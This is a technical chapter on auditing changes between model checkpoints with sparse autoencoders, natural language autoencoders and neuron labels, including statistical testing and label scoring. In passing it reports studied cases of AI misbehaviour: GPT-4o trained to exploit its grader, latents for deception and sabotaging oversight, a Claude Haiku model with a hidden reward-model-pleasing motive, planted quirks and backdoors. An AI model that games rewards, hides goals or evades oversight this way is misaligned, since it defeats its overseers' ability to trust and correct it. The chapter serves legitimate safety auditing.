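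## Ranking the changes and allowing for chance

Thousands of changed latents can remain after the checks for artefacts, and the reviewer has to decide which to read first and which to attribute to chance. Both decisions are simplest when one fixed dictionary is used for both checkpoints, because the reviewer can then compare each latent's strength in the reference and the candidate on the same text.

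### Three scores and three orders

The most direct score is the change in mean activation, which Wang and colleagues calculated over all the tokens in their test conversations except those in the system message.

A second score is the change in a latent's firing frequency, the share of documents in which it is active. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* both rank latents this way. The second paper first takes the latent's maximum strength in each text, so that a long text counts only once. Both papers apply the score to text the models wrote, but it works just as well on two checkpoints' own activations.

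The third score divides the change in the mean by the latent's usual spread. The common version is Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}^{\text{cand}} - \bar{x}^{\text{ref}}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{cand}}^2 + s_{\text{ref}}^2}{2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean over prompts and $s_{\text{cand}}$ and $s_{\text{ref}}$ are the standard deviations.

The table applies all three to five invented latents, measured on 1,000 prompts of equal length. Ranks are in brackets.

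| Latent | Mean strength | Prompts where it fires | Change in mean | Change in frequency | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation format | 5.00 → 6.00 | 95% → 97% | 1.00 (1) | 2 points (3) | 0.25 (3) |
| First-person narrative | 0.40 → 0.60 | 20% → 30% | 0.20 (2) | 10 points (2) | 0.23 (4) |
| Polite phrasing | 0.20 → 0.35 | 40% → 70% | 0.15 (3) | 30 points (1) | 0.63 (2) |
| End of sentence | 1.00 → 1.10 | 100% → 100% | 0.10 (4) | 0 points (5) | 2.00 (1) |
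| Hidden trigger | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0% → 0.2% | 0.02 (5) | 0.2 points (4) | 0.06 (5) |

Each score ranks a different latent first. The mean favours latents that are strong everywhere. Frequency favours latents that have spread to new texts, and doesn't change when a latent only becomes stronger where it already fired. Cohen's $d$ favours latents that barely vary, so a shift of 0.10 in a very steady latent outranks a shift of 1.00 in a variable one.

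The choice of score matters less in some data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used Cohen's $d$ to find latents that separate reasoning from other text, and two alternative scores gave qualitatively similar results. Checking what a paper means by "standardised" also helps, because the score may divide every latent's difference by the same number, which cannot change their order. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) did this in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, where they looked for latents behind the philosophical vocabulary that Qwen3-1.7B uses when asked about itself. The latent with the largest raw difference came only 15th by their standardised score because that score also averaged in a second comparison.

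### Rare latents under an average

The hidden trigger latent, which a reviewer would most want to see, ranks last by both the mean and Cohen's $d$. Its average strength on the two prompts that activate it is 10, higher than the mean of any other latent in the table, but its mean over all 1,000 prompts is only 0.02 because it is zero on the other 998.

It makes sense to rank latents separately for each category of prompt that matters, because this can undo the dilution. Suppose a separate set of 100 prompts covers the trigger's subject, and the latent fires on half of them at strength 10. Its mean change on that set is 5, which would put it at the top of the list.

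Wang and colleagues' results show how much the list depends on the prompts. Their original ranking used prompts chosen to bring out malicious answers. For a GPT-4o that they had trained to exploit flaws in its grading, they ranked latents on tests of lying about tools, sabotaging oversight and inventing facts. They steered the top 100 latents from this ranking and found one for deception and one for descriptions of crimes, neither of which had been among their original ten.

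Generic prompts can completely hide a narrow change. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared twelve versions of Gemma 3 1B with the models they came from. Each version had a planted quirk about Italian food or military submarines. On 50 generic prompts, the share of relevant latents was above the noise floor for only one of the twelve. The paper used very small models and one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, and a larger dictionary might do better.

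Targeted prompts cover only the subjects that somebody thought of. For the rest, a reviewer can keep a second list of latents, ranked by their largest change on any single prompt. This list will be noisy, since one odd prompt can put a latent near the top, but it also gives rare latents a chance to appear there.

### False flags among a million latents

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had really changed. With a threshold of 0.001, a test wrongly flags an unchanged latent one time in a thousand. In a dictionary of a million latents where nothing has changed, the expected number of false flags is

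$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$$

If 200 latents had really changed and the test detected them all, the list would have about 1,200 entries, and five in six would be false positives.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a million latents, keeping the chance of even one false flag below 5% means flagging only latents with a p-value below 0.00000005, and few real changes are clear enough to meet that threshold.

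The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which two statisticians published in 1995, accepts some false flags and limits their share. The false discovery rate is the expected proportion of false flags among all flags, and *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that controlling it is much less conservative than Bonferroni, which is why exploratory studies use it. For $m$ tests and a target rate $q$, the procedure is:

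1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the $i$-th p-value with $(i/m)\,q$.
3. Find the last p-value in the order that is at or below its limit.
4. Flag that latent and every latent before it.

With ten latents and a target of 5%, the limits rise in steps of 0.005:

| Position | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
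| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.20 to 0.91 | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

The last success is at position 5, so the procedure flags the first five latents, including the third, which missed its own limit. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would have flagged six latents, and Bonferroni would have flagged two.

The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way, which nobody has established for latents. It is also an average over many comparisons, so more than 5% of a particular list can be false. Finally, it covers only the list as a whole. If the procedure flags 400 latents, about 20 of them false, and the reviewer investigates only the ten with alarming labels, most of those ten could still be among the 20.

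### Prompts as the unit of evidence

All these calculations need valid p-values, and the easiest way to get invalid ones is to count every token as a separate observation. Tokens from one prompt share a subject, a style and a speaker, so a latent that is active on one token is likely to be active on many of the others.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with a design effect. If each prompt has $k$ tokens and the correlation between tokens of the same prompt is $\rho$, then $n$ tokens are worth only

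$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 200 prompts of 500 tokens each, with a correlation of 0.1. The 100,000 tokens are worth about 1,965, and the true standard error is seven times the one that a token-level test would use. A difference that seems to be five standard errors from zero is really 0.7 standard errors away.

The latents that matter most may be among the worst affected. Wang and colleagues noticed that many of their ten misalignment latents represent properties of long stretches of text, such as a sarcastic tone, rather than particular words. These latents stay active for many tokens in a row, which makes $\rho$ large.

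The remedy is to resample whole prompts. For a bootstrap, the reviewer draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keeps all the tokens of each drawn prompt from both checkpoints, and recalculates the change. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the change varies. If the models wrote several answers to each prompt, those answers have to stay together too. Label shuffling should also swap the labels of whole prompts, not of single tokens.

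With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching Bonferroni's limit for a million latents would take about 20 million shuffles. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen avoided needing so many by recording only the largest difference among all 32,000 or so latents in each shuffle. A high percentile of these maxima gives one threshold that is valid for every latent at once. Over 200 shuffles, the maxima averaged 1.43, while the largest real difference was 31.55.

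However, they shuffled individual answers, and they had generated 100 answers to each of only 40 prompts. Their bootstrap also resampled answers, so its narrow interval for the top latent's rank (first or second) shows how much the rank would vary with new answers to the same prompts. New prompts could change the ranks more. The difference of 31.55 is so far above the shuffled values that it would probably also exceed the values from a shuffle by prompt, but a difference of 4 might not.

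### A minimum effect size

Even a perfectly valid test answers a question that is too easy. Further training moves nearly every weight slightly, so nearly every latent's true change is something other than zero, and enough data will reveal it. If a latent's average change is one hundredth of the standard deviation of its changes across prompts, the test statistic is

$$z = 0.01 \times \sqrt{n}$$

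The test statistic is 0.3 with 1,000 prompts, 3.2 with 100,000 and 10 with a million. With more prompts, the latent's difference goes from undetectable to overwhelmingly significant, but it is no more important. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not help, because it limits the share of false positives and these differences are real.

A reviewer therefore has to set a minimum effect size and test whether the change exceeds that minimum rather than zero. The noise floor from null comparisons is a natural starting point for the minimum. With a minimum of 0.14 and a standard error of 0.02, a change of 0.20 is three standard errors above the minimum and passes. A change of 0.15 is half a standard error above it and fails, although it is 7.5 standard errors from zero. The conventional labels for Cohen's $d$ (0.2 is small, 0.8 is large) are a poor substitute because they aren't based on risk.

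Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) applied both requirements in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a small study of GPT-2. They compared 61 prompts on which the model failed a simple grammar task with 239 on which it succeeded, using one averaged measurement per prompt to avoid the problem with tokens. Of 24,576 latents, 146 were significant after the Holm correction, which is slightly more lenient than Bonferroni, and 105 had a Cohen's $d$ above 0.8 in either direction. They plotted effect size against significance and treated only latents that were high on both as strong candidates. They chose Holm over Benjamini-Hochberg because they planned to examine every flagged latent by hand.

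Their strongest latent, with $d = 2.93$, easily passed both requirements but was still misleading. It was labelled "cryptographic keys" and fired almost only on prompts in which someone hands over "the keys". GPT-2 failed 42 of those 45 prompts and only 19 of the other 255, so the latent was responding to a word that happened to go with failure. When they generated new prompt sets with five different seeds, it ranked first only once.

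If each checkpoint writes its own answers, a latent may activate differently only because the answers differ. Comparing the checkpoints on identical text avoids this problem. A high rank also doesn't show that a latent affects behaviour. In one example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the model's answer, while removing the 23rd clearly changed it.

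A minimum based on averages would also remove the hidden trigger latent, whose $d$ was 0.06. That latent could not pass a significance test either. If a latent fires on $k$ prompts in the candidate and none in the reference, and each firing was equally likely to occur in either model, the two-sided p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^k$. With two firings, the p-value is 0.5. Meeting the Bonferroni threshold for a million latents takes 26 firings, or about 13,000 prompts if the latent fires on 0.2% of them. For a watchlist of 100 latents chosen before the comparison, 12 firings are enough, which takes about 24 targeted prompts if the latent fires on half of them. For rare hazards, choosing the latents and prompts in advance therefore helps far more than a better statistical correction.

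### Testing on fresh prompts

A reviewer who has no watchlist can choose candidate latents using one set of prompts and test them on another. If nothing has changed in a million latents, the 100 most extreme will still have p-values of about 0.0001 or less on the prompts used to select them. On fresh prompts, only about five of those 100 will fall below 0.05. The second test also has to correct for only 100 latents instead of a million. Fresh prompts also give a fairer estimate of each change's size, because latents reach the top of a ranking partly through luck.

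*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation in a method for comparing what two models write. The method groups prompts into contexts by subject and collects answers from both models. It then splits the prompts in each context into two sets, keeping all the answers to a prompt in the same set. A language model reads about 20 answers from each of the two models and describes how they differ.

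Another language model then tests the description. It receives one held-out prompt and answer at a time, with no label showing which model wrote the answer, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the first model. Pope and colleagues summarise the scores by their AUC, the probability that a random answer from the first model scores higher than one from the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They keep the descriptions that pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a 5% false discovery rate.

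The researchers tested whether the method finds real differences by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a Buddhist or someone who wants power. They used 36 personas, with four runs for each, and looked for each persona using prompts written for the other 35. Every run recovered the persona in at least one context, and on average runs recovered it in 65% of contexts. The average AUC was 0.94.

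One context out of 35 is a generous standard for success, and the results varied widely around the average. The persona who wants to influence the world emerged in 88% of contexts, but the one opposed to LGBTQ rights emerged in only 10%, probably because Gemini tended to avoid playing the part. Pope and colleagues also chose personas that show up clearly in free text. The experiment shows that the method finds broad, obvious changes, which are the easiest to find.

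Pope and colleagues checked for invented differences with a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They used 135 contexts about personality and values, where this training should have had little effect, and none of the descriptions was confirmed in any of three runs. The same contexts produced 108 confirmed differences for a Llama model retrained on another model's reasoning, and 41 for a model in which they had edited ten facts. The edits had side effects that a standard yes-or-no questionnaire missed. For example, one edited fact had the answer Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model began to describe entertainers as political figures from Albania and the Soviet Union.

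The zero is encouraging, but the forgetful model was not a true null comparison, since it did differ from the original. On prompts that asked the models to complete sentences from Wikipedia, about ten of 50 descriptions passed, mostly because the model had become vaguer and less accurate. The zero may also partly reflect limited sensitivity. Pope and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest AUC that can pass with $N$ blind judgements:

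$$\text{AUC}_{\min} \approx 0.5 + \frac{z}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

With 135 descriptions and the strictest limit, $z$ is about 3.4, which gives:

| Blind judgements per description | Smallest AUC that passes |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.719 |
| 120 | 0.679 |
| 200 | 0.638 |
| 400 | 0.598 |

With the 400 judgements used for the forgetful model, a single real difference with an AUC of 0.55 would usually have gone unnoticed. The limits are less strict when many differences are real.

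The number of descriptions that pass also depends on the judge. For the edited model, an average of 29 per set of prompts passed with one judge, but only 14 and 17 with two others. Pope and colleagues also warn that the method can miss rare or adversarial failures because it samples typical answers.

A developer can use the same design on latents by ranking them on half the prompts and testing the top-ranked ones on the other half. Like label shuffling, this guards only against luck in the choice of prompts, so the developer still needs the null comparisons.

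### Knockoffs for correlated latents

Testing latents one at a time can also flag one underlying change more than once, because several latents often represent nearly the same thing, as Wang and colleagues' sarcasm latents do. Model-X knockoffs can identify the latents that carry information that the others don't, while still controlling the false discovery rate.

For each latent, the method creates an artificial copy, the knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection to the outcome beyond what the real latents already carry. A classifier then receives all the originals and all the knockoffs. If the classifier gives latent $j$ a weight of $\beta_j$ and its knockoff a weight of $\tilde{\beta}_j$, the latent's score is

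$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

A latent with no information of its own is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are luck. The method selects latents with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to the small model Pythia-70M to find latents that help to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With 4,096 sentences and a target rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of 512 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had equally large negative scores.

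The guarantee requires knockoffs that match the joint distribution of the latents exactly. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, but latents are far from Gaussian, since they are zero on most text and occasionally large. The 10% is therefore better read as a target than as a proven bound. The other 75% of the latents may still carry relevant signal, though Enkhbayar concludes that they don't. A latent can fail to be selected because there is too little data or because a similar latent already supplies its information.

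The method also needed more sentences than latents to estimate the correlations. Enkhbayar therefore kept only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, a filter that would discard the hidden trigger before testing. To compare checkpoints, a developer could use the classifier to predict which checkpoint produced each set of activations, but every prompt would then appear twice, so the observations would no longer be independent. Knockoffs seem most useful late in the process, for removing duplicates from a few hundred confirmed changes. For the first pass through a large dictionary, testing on held-out prompts with a minimum effect size needs fewer assumptions.

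## Labelling changed latents automatically

Even a well-tested list of changed latents identifies each one only by a number, and a reviewer can't judge latent 48,213 without knowing what it represents. A person needs several minutes to read the evidence for one latent, so 5,000 latents would take more than 400 hours at five minutes each. Researchers therefore use a language model to write the labels, and they check only some of them by hand.

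### From a number to a label

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text, record how strongly the latent is active on each token, and collect passages that activate it.
2. List the output tokens that the latent makes more likely.
3. Give the passages and tokens to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description.
4. Give the description to a second language model, the scorer, and measure how well it predicts the latent's activity on text that the explainer did not see.

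Pipelines differ in which passages they show the explainer. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses only the ten that activate the latent most. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) uses 40, four from each tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths. *Group-SAE* (2024) shows ten activating passages alongside ten random ones, so the explainer can also identify what the latent does not respond to. For a changed latent, the passages should come from both checkpoints, because the text that activates it most may differ between them.

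For the output tokens, one uses the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has a row for each token in the vocabulary and turns the model's final activation into a score for every possible next token. Multiplying the latent's decoder vector $d$ by the same matrix gives

$$s = W_U d$$

and the tokens with the highest scores are the ones the latent promotes directly. The toy "chemistry" latent had direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the row for "acid" is (0.1, 1, 1), that token scores 1.4, and if the row for "poem" is (1, 0.2, −0.3), it scores −0.12. The latent pushes the model towards "acid" and very slightly away from "poem". This calculation ignores whatever later layers do with the latent, so it is most informative near the end of the model. Many pipelines skip it and label a latent from its passages alone.

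### Scoring a label

The simplest way to score a label is detection, in which the scorer reads the label and a passage and predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer predicts whether they match the label. In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths.

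Suppose an explainer has labelled a latent "instructions for making weapons". The scorer sees the label and 120 new passages, one at a time:

| Test passages | Number | Scorer predicts activity | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, strongest quarter | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Active, second quarter | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Active, third quarter | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Active, weakest quarter | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Inactive, chosen at random | 40 | 2 | 95% |
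| Inactive, but a similar latent is active | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The scorer recognises 28 of the 40 active passages, or 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on active and inactive passages, so with the random passages it is

$$\frac{0.70 + 0.95}{2} = 0.825$$

where guessing would give 0.5. With the harder inactive passages it falls to 0.60. Those might be news reports about arms sales or scenes from thrillers, and the label is not precise enough to exclude them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes both kinds of inactive passage, up to 50 of each per latent. It also has two different language models write labels and test each other's, which makes it less likely that a label succeeds because the explainer and the scorer share a quirk.

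The number of test passages matters when a decision depends on one latent. The 0.825 above has a standard error of about 0.04. With five active and five inactive passages, as in *Decoding Dark Matter*, the standard error would be about 0.11, and a good label could easily look mediocre. Tests this small are fine for comparing the average quality of two dictionaries, which is their purpose in most papers.

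A high score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because on some tests a rule that ignores the label can score well. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their labels. The code that built these tests put an average of 1.9 marks on active passages and 3.6 on inactive ones. On 500 latents from GPT-2, a rule that only counts marks, and is given the number used on inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the labels reached 0.838. On another 500 latents, a cruder rule that is not given that number and must infer it scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models.

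Chen found no sign that the language models were exploiting the mark count, and does not conclude that published rankings of latents are wrong. But an absolute score of 0.84 doesn't show that a label is any good if a rule that ignores the label can score 0.97. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score such a rule achieves on the same passages, and next to the score for a shuffled label, meaning one taken from another latent. On passages built without the giveaways, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it used the right labels and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. That gap is much better evidence for the labels than high accuracy or plausible wording.

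Some latents may have no describable meaning, so it is useful to check for this before rewriting a label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test that needs no label. It shows a language model five passages, one of which does not activate the latent, and asks it to find that intruder. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If the model can't find the intruder even when the other passages activate the latent strongly, a new label is unlikely to help.

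### Labels that fit the wrong part of the change

Labels describe strong activations best. In the example, the label fits the strongest half of the active passages but mostly fails on the weakest quarter. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* finds the same decline, though a smaller one for transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its output.

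This is especially a problem when comparing checkpoints, because the weak activations may be what changed. Suppose a latent fires with strength 10 on the 1% of prompts about making weapons, in both checkpoints. In the candidate, it also fires with strength 1 on the 20% of prompts that mention a person by name, so its mean strength across all prompts rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The strongest passages are the same as before, so the explainer writes "instructions for making weapons", and the reviewer concludes that the candidate now represents weapons more strongly. But the whole increase comes from prompts that the label does not cover. The remedy is to write a second label from the passages where the latent's strength differs most between the reference and the candidate.

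A label based on passages also describes what triggers a latent, which may be quite different from what the latent does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The example is a neuron, one of the model's own hidden units, rather than a latent from a dictionary, but the labelling problem is the same. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the model's running activation. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 adds "John" when the model has to name either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description covers only when the neuron is active and does not mention John.

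Password cracking and the New Testament have nothing obvious in common, so someone who read only the activating passages would probably decide that the neuron is a meaningless mixture. The connection is the neuron's output, "John". The neuron produces it through negative activations, which flip the sign of its vector, so a list of tokens promoted by the unflipped vector would also have missed the connection. For safety, a latent's output usually matters more than its trigger. A latent that fires on medical questions could make the model more likely to answer them, refuse them or get them wrong, and its trigger label would be the same in all three cases.

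Training can also change a latent's use after somebody has labelled it. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy" early in training, then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but a label from the first stage would be useless by the last. A developer who uses one dictionary and one set of labels for many checkpoints risks relying on outdated labels in every comparison. The developer can easily detect this by scoring the old label separately on each checkpoint. If "instructions for making weapons" scores 0.83 on the reference and 0.62 on the candidate, then the latent's use has changed, even if its average strength is the same.

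### Measuring whether a description is useful

Labels can also be too narrow or too vague. "Uses the character |" is precise, but a reviewer can't tell from it that the model now writes more tables. "Gives better answers" is too broad to check. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues propose separate measures for these two problems and apply them to descriptions of how two models' answers differ.

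Each model answered the same 1,000 prompts once, drawn from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. The first method had a language model note the differences within each pair of answers, then grouped similar notes and summarised each group. The second ran the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and ranked that model's latents by how much their firing frequency changed between the two models' answers. A language model then relabelled the top latents and turned them into hypotheses about how the models differ.

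A language model then judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. It saw both answers in random order and decided which one fitted the hypothesis better, or that neither did. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge chose an answer, and accuracy is the share of those choices that matched the model named in the hypothesis:

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_{\text{right}} + n_{\text{wrong}}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{right}} + n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

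Earlier work had combined the two into a single score, equivalent to

$$\text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the same model, scores 0.1. A behaviour that appears on every prompt but points to the right model only 55% of the time also scores 0.1, even though the first is a clear difference and the second is barely one.

Three language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness (how much it would matter if true) and for abstraction, where 1 is a pattern in single tokens and 5 is a broad tendency in behaviour. The last measure, the acceptance rate, is the share of hypotheses that the judge accepts on the same data used to generate them. It measures only consistency with that data, so a high rate doesn't show that the hypotheses hold on new prompts.

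One of the tests used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which had become harmful more generally. Four of the resulting hypotheses show how differently the measures can rank the same findings:

| Method | Hypothesis about the fine-tuned model | Accuracy | Frequency | Interestingness | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
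| Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| SAE | Gives counter-intuitive or harmful advice as a simple, confident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 | 5.0 |
| SAE | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 | 3.33 |

Safety reviewers most need the harmful-advice hypothesis, but it would rank far below the hypothesis about short answers, with a combined score of 0.034 against 0.73. Everyday prompts give a model few chances to offer dangerous advice, so a low frequency on WildChat is weak evidence of how the model behaves when somebody asks for advice. The perfect accuracy also calls for some caution, because it comes from only 17 prompts (3.4% of 500), and the true accuracy could be as low as about 84%.

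Three of the hypotheses describe the same harm, but their frequencies range from 3.4% to 17.2%. Frequency evidently depends on the wording as well as the behaviour, so it is risky to use as a threshold. The interestingness ratings are just as sensitive to wording. The plain statement that the model gives dangerous advice scored 2.67, while the odd hypothesis about connecting words scored 4.33.

Kempf and colleagues also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview. Both methods found changes that Google had not documented. The stable version wrote in a more conversational, narrative way, and the preview used more headings, tables and mathematical notation. The researchers confirmed the formatting changes by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language,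 appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%. For the tables, the language-model method produced the hypothesis that the preview organises information in tables (abstraction 3.0), and the SAE method produced the hypothesis that it uses more pipes and hyphens (1.33). Both are true, but only the first is much use to a reviewer. The hypotheses averaged 63% accuracy for the language-model method and 72% for the SAE method, compared with at least 87% for both in the tests on fine-tuned models. Hypotheses may also be less accurate for successive versions of other real products, because the differences are subtler than the ones researchers plant.

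Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The hypotheses instead described shorter, more repetitive answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. To find out why, the researchers confirmed that the model made the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. They then looked for WildChat prompts that could reveal it and found only 57 in 1,000. They sampled 200 answers to each of these prompts from each model. Fewer than 7% of the answers reflected the assumption, and the fine-tuned model made it no more often than the original. The result was the same on 513 suitable prompts from a larger search.

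The judge was unreliable on this question too. Two answers about packing for Morocco both advised modest clothing "especially for women", but the judge decided that one assumed a female user and the other did not. Even a better judge could not have made the comparison work, because the behaviour hardly appeared in the text. The researchers think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. They recommend manually checking any hypothesis with serious consequences, and they don't think either method is ready to be used alone as a safety audit.

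### Explanations of whole activations

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic, do without a dictionary. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer (AV) turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor (AR) turns those paragraphs back into an activation. Training rewards a small error:

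$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h)) \rVert^2$$

The two copies first learn from summaries of text written by Claude, because without this step the verbalizer produces nonsense. After this step, the explanations account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to between 60% and 80%.

The method has already explained one odd change in a checkpoint. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's explanations showed "Russian" in the activations well before the answer began, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples with questions translated into English but answers still in the original language.

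A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The habits shared one hidden motive, which was to do whatever the model believed a reward model (the system that scores answers in training) would score highly. An automated auditor had to discover this motive. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Auditors with SAEs found latents for single habits, including the chocolate one, but not the idea that connected them. Even if every latent is labelled correctly, the labels may not show why the latents changed together.

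However, at least 85% of the NLA attempts failed. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits auditors found, and an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

NLA explanations can also be false. While Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, the explanation quoted a line about a white jacket that was nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such statements against the source text and found that general themes were right more often than names and quotations. Statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers recommend reading for repeated themes and confirming anything important with another method. These checks only covered statements about the text, though, and there is no similar record for checking statements about the model's intentions.

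Training for reconstruction doesn't solve this problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore checks whether each claim in an explanation is true of the activation. True claims do contribute more to reconstruction than false ones, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the effect too noisy for checking individual claims.

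More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims either. Their rate stayed roughly level in the Claude NLAs as training continued, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it grows in NLAs for open models. The paper also reports that a training signal based on the whole range of activations compatible with a text slows this growth. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims with extensions such as reading several layers and positions at once, but found that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

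A developer could use an NLA to explain the same token's activation in both checkpoints and look for themes that recur in only one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that an NLA usually still works on other fine-tuned versions of its model, though they did not study this carefully. A null comparison is essential, because the wording of the explanations varies from sample to sample even for a single activation. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining ten positions in each of 1,000 prompts would take 10 million tokens for two checkpoints. That is reasonable for following up a ranked list but not for scanning everything.

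In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trained a language model to take a direction and write passages that strongly activate it. These are easier to check, because running the original model on them shows whether they work. The method could activate 89% of SAE latents that it had not seen in training. It also recovered the planted behaviour of backdoored models more often than a search through existing text, which can find only what the text contains. That makes it promising for rare changes. A reviewer still has to work out what the passages have in common, and the passages represent only the strongest activations.

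### Reading neurons directly

Researchers built dictionaries because individual neurons seemed impossible to read. Several studies in 2026 dispute that neurons are unreadable. The first, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project started by Cammarata had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, using an older model and weaker tools.

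Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions that AI agents had written for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is a stronger test than detection because it shows that the description captures what the model uses the neuron for. Both results apply mainly to strong activations, and the detection test used random text, which is the easier kind of inactive passage to rule out.

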